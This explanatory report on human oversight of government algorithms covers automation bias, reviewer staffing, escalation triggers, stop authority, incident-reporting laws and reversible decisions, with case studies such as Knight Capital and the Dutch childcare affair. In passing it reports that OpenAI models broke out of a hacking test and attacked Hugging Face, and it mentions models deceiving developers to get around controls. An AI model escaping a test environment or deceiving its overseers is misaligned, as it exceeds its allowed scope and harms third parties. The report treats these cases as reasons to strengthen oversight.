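For years governments required human oversight of algorithms without much evidence that it worked. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies required, and that the policies made matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt faulty tools. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and that the public should get a say in whether to approve it.

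The evidence in that article predates the widespread use of language models, but newer experiments have found similar problems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for one group the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the other, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample was small and no patients were involved. Still, the doctors were trained and free to ignore the advice, and half of it was wrong, a much higher error rate than most systems in use would have.

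In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at similar rates. With biased recommendations, they followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time. The participants were not making real hires, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might take more care. But the result raises a concern for any agency that relies on its staff to notice a model's bias, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

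Human review helps in some conditions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (an effect size of −0.23). But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

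This suggests giving reviewers the cases and evidence on which they have an advantage. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did something like this. For about half of its roughly 106,000 women, AI rated the risk of each scan, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The AI-supported group needed 44% less reading work and had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Follow-up results in 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women emerged between screenings in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other, so the reduction in reading did not lead to more missed cancers. The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. But it shows that an organisation can cut human review of low-risk cases without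 losing accuracy, provided the risk scores are good.

The main lesson for the benefits agency is that its caseworkers' value comes from the pay record. As models improve, a caseworker who looks at the same data as the model will have less to contribute. The caseworker will also see fewer errors, which makes it harder to stay alert for them.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who rarely catches errors can still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what the system did.

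For example, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

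The safety board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. It criticised the company for supervising its operators badly and for doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

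Vasquez was partly to blame, since an attentive driver could probably have braked in time. But Uber decided how many people sat in the car, what the software could recognise and whether the emergency brakes worked. Vasquez had the least control over those decisions of anyone involved, and was the only person to face criminal charges.

A caseworker who approves a wrong debt could end up in the same position. A checklist from EDPS (2026) recommends that failures lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", with an analysis of what went wrong and why. It also recommends reconsidering the oversight arrangements whenever the system is updated, because a change in the system's logic can make the staff's training obsolete. The benefits agency can also have the accountable owner sign off on the number of caseworkers. If a caseworker then misses an error because there was no time to open the file,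 the agency's records will show who approved the staffing level.

### How many reviewers the agency needs

Before the agency promises human review, it can work out whether the promise is realistic. Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to open the pay record, compare it with the claim, and write down a conclusion. The agency should measure this by timing careful reviews, since the current average may already reflect hurried ones.

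- The 48 daily flags take 48 × 20 = 960 minutes, or 16 hours.
- A caseworker has about six productive hours a day, after breaks, meetings and other duties.
- 16 ÷ 6 = 2.7, so the agency needs three caseworkers.

If the agency employs only one caseworker, that person has 360 minutes for 48 files, or 7.5 minutes each. The decision would still have a person's name on it, and the agency could still truthfully say that a caseworker reviews every flag. If the hurried caseworker catches half of the wrong flags, 300 of the 600 people wrongly flagged each year would get letters demanding a total of $450,000 they do not owe.

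When one of the three caseworkers is away, the other two have 12 hours a day for 16 hours of work, so they either fall behind by 12 files a day or spend only 15 minutes on each file. The agency should let the files wait, because a late letter does less harm than a wrong one. It also needs a fourth trained person to cover holidays and illness.

By the same calculation, if a manager lowered the score that triggers a flag so that the model flagged 96 people a day, the review would take 32 hours and need six caseworkers. A manager who can change the score but not the staffing can quietly turn a proper review into a formality. The agency can prevent this by requiring the owner to approve any change to the score together with the staffing for it.

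### Detecting rubber-stamping

The simplest warning sign is the override rate, the share of flags that caseworkers reject. The agency expects about 12 wrong flags a week. If caseworkers reject only one or two a week, either they are missing errors or the model is much more accurate than expected. Comparing individual caseworkers also helps if the agency assigns files at random. Over a month of about 320 files each, three caseworkers should each find roughly 16 wrong flags. If two find 15 and 18 but the third finds one, the agency should look at how the third works.

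But all three may miss the same errors, and then the override rate will look consistent and reassuring. The agency can check for this by planting test cases, which are realistic files with a known mistake. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Caseworkers should know that the agency uses test cases, but not which files they are, and someone must remove each one before it results in a letter.

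Suppose the agency plants 20 wrong flags over a month and the caseworkers catch 12, or 60%. In an ordinary week they also reject 12 unplanted flags, which is the most the agency tolerates. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 20 wrong flags that week, and the true error rate is 8.3%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 test cases. The real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, which would mean 15 to 30 wrong flags a week, still more than the agency tolerates.

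The agency should look at the workload before it blames anyone for a poor result. It should also check whether its software makes agreement easier than disagreement. If a caseworker can accept a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, many will accept doubtful ones. A better form would have the caseworker enter the income and dates from the pay record before it displays the software's figure. Accepting the flag then takes as much work as rejecting it, and the software can highlight any difference between the two figures.

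The detection rate also affects how the owner should interpret the weekly count. If caseworkers find 60% of the wrong flags, about 40 flags will have been wrong by the time the count reaches the trigger of 24.

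## Setting escalation triggers and the authority to stop a system

The agency's trigger of 24 wrong flags in a week counts only the errors that caseworkers notice. If they catch 60% of errors, the model's wrong-flag rate could triple to 15% without setting off the trigger.

An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that when met requires a matter to go to someone with more authority within a stated time. The agency needs a trigger that doesn't depend on how alert its caseworkers are, and someone who can switch the model off when the condition is met.

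### The parts of a trigger

Organisations often measure their AI systems without deciding what a bad measurement should lead to. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that governance frequently ends at reporting. Staff watch dashboards and write reviews, but have little guidance on when to escalate a problem or restrict the system. A complete trigger has six parts:

| Part | The agency's choice |
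|---|---|
| Indicator | Wrong flags in a random sample of 100 of the week's 240 |
| Threshold | 10 |
| Data source | A caseworker who re-examines the sampled files without seeing the first caseworker's conclusion |
| Recipient | The head of debt recovery, or the deputy |
| Deadline | One working day to record a decision |
| Default action if nobody responds | The letter software holds all new debt letters |

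The default action matters most when the recipient of an escalation is ill, busy or unsure. If the default is to carry on, an owner can keep a faulty model running by not answering an email. Designers of secure computer systems have long preferred the opposite default, in which nothing proceeds without approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies this default to AI agents and adds responses milder than blocking an action, such as narrowing what the agent may do.

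The deadline should depend on how fast harm builds up. At a wrong-flag rate of 15%, the model wrongly flags about five more people each working day than the agency tolerates, so a one-day deadline is acceptable. A system that does the same harm in a minute needs an automatic stop.

The data source has to keep working when other things go wrong. A short-staffed team might skip the audit, so the agency should treat a missed audit as if it had found 10 wrong flags. Auditing 100 files at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours, slightly more than one caseworker's productive week.

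### Pairing risks with safeguards

The wrong-flag rate is an indicator of risk. The share of errors that caseworkers catch is an indicator that a safeguard works. The number of people who get wrong letters depends on both:

- With a wrong-flag rate of 5% and caseworkers who catch 60% of errors, the agency sends 240 × 5% × 40% = 4.8 wrong letters a week.
- With a rate of 10% and caseworkers who catch 90%, it sends 240 × 10% × 10% = 2.4.

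The model in the second case is twice as bad but leads to half as many wrong letters, so an agency that monitored only the model would worry about the wrong case.

An if-then rule connects the two indicators. For example, if the audit finds 10 or more wrong flags and caseworkers caught fewer than 90% of the planted errors in the past month, a second caseworker has to approve every debt until the owner finds the cause. The audit also helps show how well caseworkers catch errors, because the agency can check how many of the wrong flags in the sample the first caseworkers had already rejected.

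AI developers use similar rules for much larger risks. SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards in response. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's then-unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

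If-then rules let people agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about how likely it is. The OpenAI case shows a weakness, since OpenAI itself set the threshold and decided how much work to pause. Many other developers' frameworks are vague about what happens after a model crosses a threshold.

### Choosing the numbers

Even if the true wrong-flag rate stays at 5%, a weekly sample of 100 flags might contain two wrong ones one week and eight the next. A threshold of six would often set off false warnings, while a threshold of 20 would miss serious problems.

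Under the binomial distribution, if the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k wrong flags in 100 is C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k files out of 100. Adding the chances for every k from the threshold to 100 gives the probability that the trigger goes off in a given week.

| Threshold | True rate 5% (false alarm) | True rate 10% | True rate 15% |
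|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | 13% | 79% | 99% |
| 10 wrong | 3% | 55% | 94% |
| 13 wrong | 0.15% | 20% | 75% |

No threshold is best in every column, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false warning takes up perhaps a day of the owner's and the head of data's time. A threshold of 10 would produce about three false warnings in two years, which seems acceptable for a 94% chance of catching a rate of 15% in the first week. A threshold of eight would produce six or seven a year, and the owner might stop taking them seriously.

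Stopping the model by mistake is more expensive. At the tolerated error rate, the model correctly flags 228 people a week, who together owe about $342,000. If the agency stopped the model without replacing it, it would delay finding that money, though it could still screen the same claims later. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before stopping the model. With a threshold of 13, a false stop would happen about once in 13 years.

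That caution makes the stop slow to trigger when the model gets only moderately worse. At a true rate of 10%, it takes five weeks on average. By then the model has wrongly flagged about 60 more people than the agency tolerates, with $90,000 in alleged debts. The agency can shorten the delay by also stopping the model after warnings in two consecutive weeks. At a true rate of 5%, any given pair of consecutive weeks has only a 0.08% chance of triggering this added rule, compared with 30% at a rate of 10% and 89% at a rate of 15%.

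These figures hold only if errors are independent, and they often aren't. One employer's badly formatted payroll file could produce a dozen wrong flags in a week, so false alarms will be somewhat more common than the table shows. The agency should also keep the old trigger of 24, because caseworkers can reach that count within two days of a sudden fault, as they did after the Friday update, while the audit spreads its 100 files over the week.

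### Triggers that need no statistics

An average can hide a disaster for a small group. If the model began to wrongly flag five extra people a week, all paid every four weeks, the overall rate would rise by only about two percentage points and the audit would probably miss it. Some events are also serious enough that nobody should wait for a second one. The agency can add triggers for these:

- **Severe harm:** A claimant loses their home, goes into hospital or dies, and a debt letter may have contributed. The owner pauses similar cases the same day, without waiting for proof of the cause.
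- **A legal warning:** A lawyer, an ombudsman or a tribunal questions in writing whether the agency may raise debts this way. The board must get a written answer within ten working days, or the agency stops raising new debts. Robodebt's officials received several such warnings, and no rule required them to act.
- **A shared cause:** Caseworkers find three wrong flags in a week with the same cause. The head of data searches for everyone else it could have affected.
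- **An unannounced change:** The results on the agency's old test claims shift overnight. No new flags reach caseworkers until someone knows why.

The legal trigger first requires an answer and stops new debts only if none arrives, because staff may object that a single nervous lawyer could otherwise halt the whole programme. A lawyer who considers the scheme lawful can usually say so in writing in less than ten days.

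### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

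Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

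Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician copying the new code onto SMARS's eight servers missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring it.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

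Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

Senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or send alerts, and it lagged during heavy trading, so its figures were inaccurate. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

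By the time Knight stopped SMARS, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. The eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The trades also helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

Knight had most of the parts of a trigger, including indicators, data and a threshold, but nobody had the job of acting on them, and the default was to keep trading. The SEC found that either a simple double-check of the servers or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the episode. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

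Once trading began, a trigger that relied on a person would have been too slow. Even a ten-minute deadline would have cost about $100 million at the average rate of loss. But in the hour and a half before the market opened, one person assigned to read the emails might have been enough.

Knight had also received an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault and added a checklist item, but it did not broadly consider whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

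### Who may stop the system

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, people may well look for the cause first, because a quick repair would spare them justifying a shutdown.

Stop authority is advance permission to suspend a system. In the benefits agency, the head of debt recovery and the deputy already have it. The people who see problems first should have a narrower version. The caseworkers' team leader could hold the day's letters for one working day, after which the owner must extend the hold or release them. A program could place the same hold whenever the model flags more than 72 people in a day, which is 50% more than usual.

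The agency needs to grant this power in advance because, when the time comes to use it, the case for keeping the model on will look strong. At a wrong-flag rate of 15%, the model still finds 204 real debts a week, worth $306,000, while the 24 additional wrong flags represent only $36,000. A manager who compares the two sums will probably leave the model on. But the agency can still collect most of the $306,000 after a pause, while a claimant who borrowed money to pay a false debt may not recover so easily. Managers are more likely to see this if they discuss it before they have a backlog and a recovery target to meet.

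Letting more people stop the system has risks. A team leader might hold letters because the team is overworked or dislikes the policy. A one-day limit and a written reason limit the harm this can do. Punishing someone for an honest false alarm would be worse, because other staff would hesitate next time. The agency should tell its staff that it chose the thresholds knowing they would produce a few false alarms.

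*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems. The governors of New York and California have also raised the idea of a "kill switch". These would be useful, but someone still has to know when to use them. In 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. Until OpenAI made that connection, a kill switch there would have done little good.

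Whoever stops a system also needs to know what will run in its place. The benefits agency could go back to the previous version of the model, have caseworkers choose claims by hand, or leave the claims for later. Leaving them is acceptable because the agency is looking for money that people owe it. If the software paid benefits, stopping it could leave people unable to buy food, so the fallback might be to repeat each person's last payment. The agency should test its fallback in advance, for instance by switching the model off for a day twice a year.

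### Who may restart it

It should be harder to restart a system than to stop it, because whoever restarts it has evidence that something went wrong. The head of debt recovery decides when the agency can use the model again, but has recovery targets and so a reason to hurry. After a stop, the agency can also require the signature of the head of appeals, who has no such targets. Both should confirm that:

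1. The head of data has found the cause, or has gone back to a version that does not have the fault.
2. The repaired model has passed a new test.
3. Staff have a list of everyone whom the fault may have affected.

To test the repaired model, the agency can run it on recent claims without sending letters and have caseworkers check 100 of its flags. The model should pass only if no more than seven of those flags are wrong. A properly repaired model, wrong 5% of the time, would pass 87% of the time. A model that was still wrong 15% of the time would pass only about 1% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time if the agency accepted any result below the stop threshold of 13. A model that was wrong 10% of the time would still pass 21% of the time, so the agency should audit more than 100 flags a week for the first month.

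The agency should also save a copy of the faulty version and its logs before anyone repairs the system. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Some incidents must be reported to an outside authority as well as to the owner. SB 53 and Article 73 set deadlines for these reports, as does the version of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

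| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Article 73 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
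| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) calls the 72-hour deadline, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a marked departure from California's law. New York's rule about when the period begins may matter as much as its length. A Californian developer might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is complete, but in New York a reasonable belief is enough to start the period. The EU requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, with 15 days as the outer limit. It also lets providers send an incomplete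 report first and the rest later, so missing details are not a reason to wait.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but providers may have little to report under it until December 2027, when the EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions take effect.

A deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. The two American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident can qualify without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception demonstrates a materially greater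 catastrophic risk, and it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of this definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local, reports that some 700 AI agents took part. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. LawAI, a legal research group, considered it "far from clear" whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois required a report. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the attack, which the state called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

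Legislators setting a reporting threshold face the same choice as the agency does with its audit. A low threshold would overwhelm a small office with reports of minor faults, while a high one would exclude the near misses that come before a disaster like Knight's loss in 2012. California's threshold looks too high if hundreds of AI agents can break into another company without triggering a mandatory report. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and notes that it still has to decide how to sort the reports.

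The EU sets separate deadlines for the most powerful general-purpose models, with a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a first report within five days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face seems to fit this category better than it fits California's definition.

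The benefits agency would not have to report anything under the two American laws, because it doesn't develop frontier models. In the EU, its supplier would have to report a serious incident, but the 15 days can begin when the agency becomes aware of it. If the agency took two weeks to tell the supplier, the supplier would have one day left. The agency should tell its supplier on the day it finds out. It should also set its own deadline, such as 72 hours, for telling its board and the ombudsman whenever it stops the model.

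## Making decisions reversible

Suspending the benefits agency's model prevents new wrong flags, but it doesn't help people who have already received a debt letter or lost money because of one. How much the agency can help them depends on reversibility, which is how fully, quickly and at what cost it can undo a decision and its effects. Most measures that improve reversibility have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

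### Restoring a model, cancelling a decision and repairing the harm

When engineers promise they can "roll back" an AI system, they usually mean they can restore an earlier version of the model. That affects only future decisions. If an agency has used the system to issue incorrect debts, for example, it still has to cancel them and repair the harm they caused.

| What the agency reverses | How | Time | What may remain |
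|---|---|---|---|
| The model | An engineer switches back to an earlier version | Minutes, if the agency has kept that version ready | Every decision that the faulty version influenced |
| A decision | A caseworker re-examines the file and withdraws the debt | About 20 minutes a file, once the agency knows which files | The money the claimant paid, and any record of the debt at another organisation |
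| The effects on a person | The agency repays the money and compensates the claimant for further losses | Weeks to years | Losses that money cannot replace |

Even restoring an earlier version of the software can go wrong. When Knight Capital's staff removed new code from seven working servers in 2012, they activated the faulty old function on those servers too. An agency should therefore test the earlier version of its system against current data and rules before needing to restore it.

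Cancelling decisions takes longer because someone has to look at each case. After the Friday update, the agency had 72 confirmed flags to re-examine, which is 24 hours of work, or less than a day and a half for three caseworkers. If nobody had noticed the fault for a year and the agency couldn't tell which claims the fault had affected, caseworkers would have to reopen up to 12,000 files. That would take 4,000 hours, as long as the original reviews, while new flags kept arriving.

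The effects on a person may be impossible to undo. The agency can return $1,500 in a day and pay the interest on a loan the claimant took out, but if the claimant was evicted, somebody else may now live in the flat. Delay makes this worse because one loss can lead to another. A person who loses their home may then have to change their child's school or give up a job.

### Estimating the exposure

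The agency can estimate how much harm a fault would do before anyone noticed it:

Exposure = decisions per day × error rate × days to detection × harm per error

If 15% of the 48 daily flags are wrong, the model wrongly flags an average of 7.2 people a day, or 36 a week. If we measure the harm of each error by the average alleged debt of $1,500, the total harm depends on how quickly the agency discovers the errors.

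| Working days to detection | Wrong flags | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | $54,000 |
| 60 | 432 | $648,000 |
| 250 (a year) | 1,800 | $2.7 million |

Detection time is often the easiest factor to reduce. For example, the agency's weekly audit would probably catch a 15% error rate in the first week.

This rough estimate is too high if caseworkers catch some of the errors. If they caught 60%, 720 of the 1,800 people would get a wrong letter and be wrongly billed a total of $1.08 million. The estimate is too low if a wrong debt harms people beyond the amount billed, for example by leading to an eviction. The formula also treats every day as equally harmful, although a claimant can usually cope with one missed payment better than with the sixth in a row.

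### Holding periods and provisional decisions

A holding period is a delay before a decision takes effect, during which the agency can cancel it without harm. Suppose the agency sends a debt letter but waits 20 working days before deducting any money. If all 48 flags each working day led to letters, 48 × 20 = 960 letters would be in the holding period at any time. At an error rate of 15%, up to 144 of them would be wrong, and the agency could withdraw those debts without refunding anyone.

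The holding period should be longer than the agency usually needs to detect a fault. At an error rate of 10%, the audit has a 55% chance of producing a warning in any given week and a 96% chance of producing at least one over four weeks. With a one-week holding period, the agency would have a 45% chance of starting to take money before the first warning.

The main drawback is that the agency collects real debts later. At the tolerated error rate, 912 of the 960 notices are correct, so at any time the delay keeps the agency from starting to collect about $1.37 million. If the government borrows at 5%, that costs it about $68,000 a year. Some people will also move or spend the money before the agency can recover it.

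It is better for the agency to delay the deduction but still send the letter. A false accusation will worry people, but the claimant is often best placed to see that the software has misread a payslip. The letter should state prominently that no payment is due yet, or some people will borrow money and pay at once.

Holding periods are a poor choice when delay does harm, for example when someone is waiting for benefits to buy food. The agency can instead make a provisional decision, which takes effect immediately but which the agency says it may change. It could pay an estimated amount now and check the details later. It could also collect a debt provisionally, deducting only $30 a fortnight until the time for disputing the debt has passed. An error would then have cost the claimant $60 after four weeks.

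The disadvantage of a provisional decision is that nobody can safely rely on it. For example, the Dutch state pays childcare benefits in advance and settles the final amount later, so a family can spend a year's benefits on childcare and then have to pay them back.

### Staged release and parallel running

In a staged release, the agency first uses a new version of the model for a small share of its work. If the new version produced 10% of the flags for two weeks and was wrong 15% of the time, it would wrongly flag about seven people, compared with 72 if it had produced all the flags.

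A small trial does less harm but also provides less evidence. A version that was wrong 10% of the time would produce about five wrong flags in those two weeks, compared with two or three at the tolerated rate, and the difference could well be due to chance. The agency would have to extend the trial to be sure, and keep running both versions in the meantime.

An organisation can also limit which users and systems a new tool reaches. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did this with AI coding assistants in October 2025, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. At first, only the agency's own staff could use the assistants, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. The agency fixed technical problems and built central monitoring during this phase, before it started to include other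 government bodies.

Parallel running means the old process continues to make the decisions while staff compare its results with the new one's. If caseworkers and the model each picked 48 claims a day and agreed on half of them, there would be 72 files to read. Reading them would take four caseworkers instead of three, plus the time spent picking claims by hand.

An organisation that retires its old system may have nothing to go back to, and IMDA warns that staff can forget how to do critical work by hand. However, retiring the old system can save money. Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, replaced its IT helpdesk system with an AI agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The benefits agency could keep using a small part of its old process by having caseworkers select some claims themselves every week.

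### Logs that identify every affected case

To cancel the right decisions, the agency needs a log that links each flag to the model version, the data it read, the caseworker's conclusion, the letter and any deductions. The log should also show whether the agency passed the debt to anyone else, such as a debt collector, because withdrawing the debt in the agency's own system won't stop the collector from calling.

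Without these logs, the agency would have to reopen every file or wait for complaints, which would leave many errors uncorrected. The agency also has to protect the logs from deletion and alteration. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete records of an agent's failures, and Tallam proposes records that reveal tampering and remain useful even if some are missing.

Storage is usually cheap, but the risk to privacy is more serious. A detailed history of people's incomes is attractive to thieves and curious staff, so the agency should restrict who can search it, and should delete it once the time for disputes and investigations has passed.

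### Suspending and reopening decisions

Countries differ on whether an official decision takes effect while someone is disputing it. In Germany, an objection generally suspends the decision automatically, with exceptions that include taxes and similar charges. In the Netherlands, an objection normally does not suspend the decision, and the person has to ask a judge to do so. Automatic suspension protects people who don't know they can ask. But it also gives people who do owe money a reason to object, because objecting delays payment. The benefits agency should probably accept that drawback, because it can still collect a real debt a few weeks later.

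An agency that discovers a fault itself needs the power to reopen decisions that nobody has disputed, but it may not have that power. In many common-law countries, an official cannot revisit a final decision unless a statute allows it. The rule exists because people need to be able to rely on what the state has told them, but it could leave an agency with a list of 500 wrong debts and no clear authority to correct them. An agency should check whether it can reopen decisions before it starts using a model.

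The effect of a flawed decision can depend on whether it was invalid or merely wrong. A wrong decision contains a mistake that the official had the power to make, such as misreading a payslip, and normally stands until someone changes it. An invalid decision is one that the official had no power to make, or made in a seriously unlawful way.

The High Court of Australia relied on this distinction in 2002. A tribunal had overlooked a letter saying that a student named Bhardwaj was too ill to attend a hearing, and ruled against him in his absence. When it found the letter, it held a new hearing and decided in his favour. The immigration minister argued that the tribunal could not decide the same case twice. The High Court disagreed, reasoning that the tribunal had denied Bhardwaj a hearing, so its first ruling had no legal force.

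The distinction also affects how many cases an agency must correct. If the software misreads some payslips, caseworkers have to find the people whose debts are wrong. If the method is unlawful, every debt that depends on it is in doubt, including those of people who really were overpaid. This is why the Australian government had to refund Robodebt payments without first establishing what each person owed. Still, people keep paying debts based on invalid decisions until a court or the agency intervenes.

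### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that repaying people may undo little of the harm from a wrong decision. For years until 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or punished them severely for small errors. It often demanded back a whole year's benefits, which could be tens of thousands of euros. A risk model helped to choose which applications officials checked, and for some time its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Much of the harm came afterwards, when officials stopped benefits without assessing the individual case or because of the slightest irregularity. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or had children taken into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

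The state has since spent heavily to put this right. About 70,000 people have come forward, and the government has recognised 44,000 of them as victims, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000. The average after a full assessment is about €40,400, according to the government's answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including about €1.7 billion for this basic compensation, and the total budget is approaching €12 billion.

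Parents with greater losses can claim more, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026. One committee handling these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), so the government is moving parents to faster routes. A foundation that runs one of these routes completes about 300 claims a month and needs to reach 675, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported. The government wants to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027 but will probably miss that date. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. Courts have not sped things up much either. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines,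 and it had missed 14,083.

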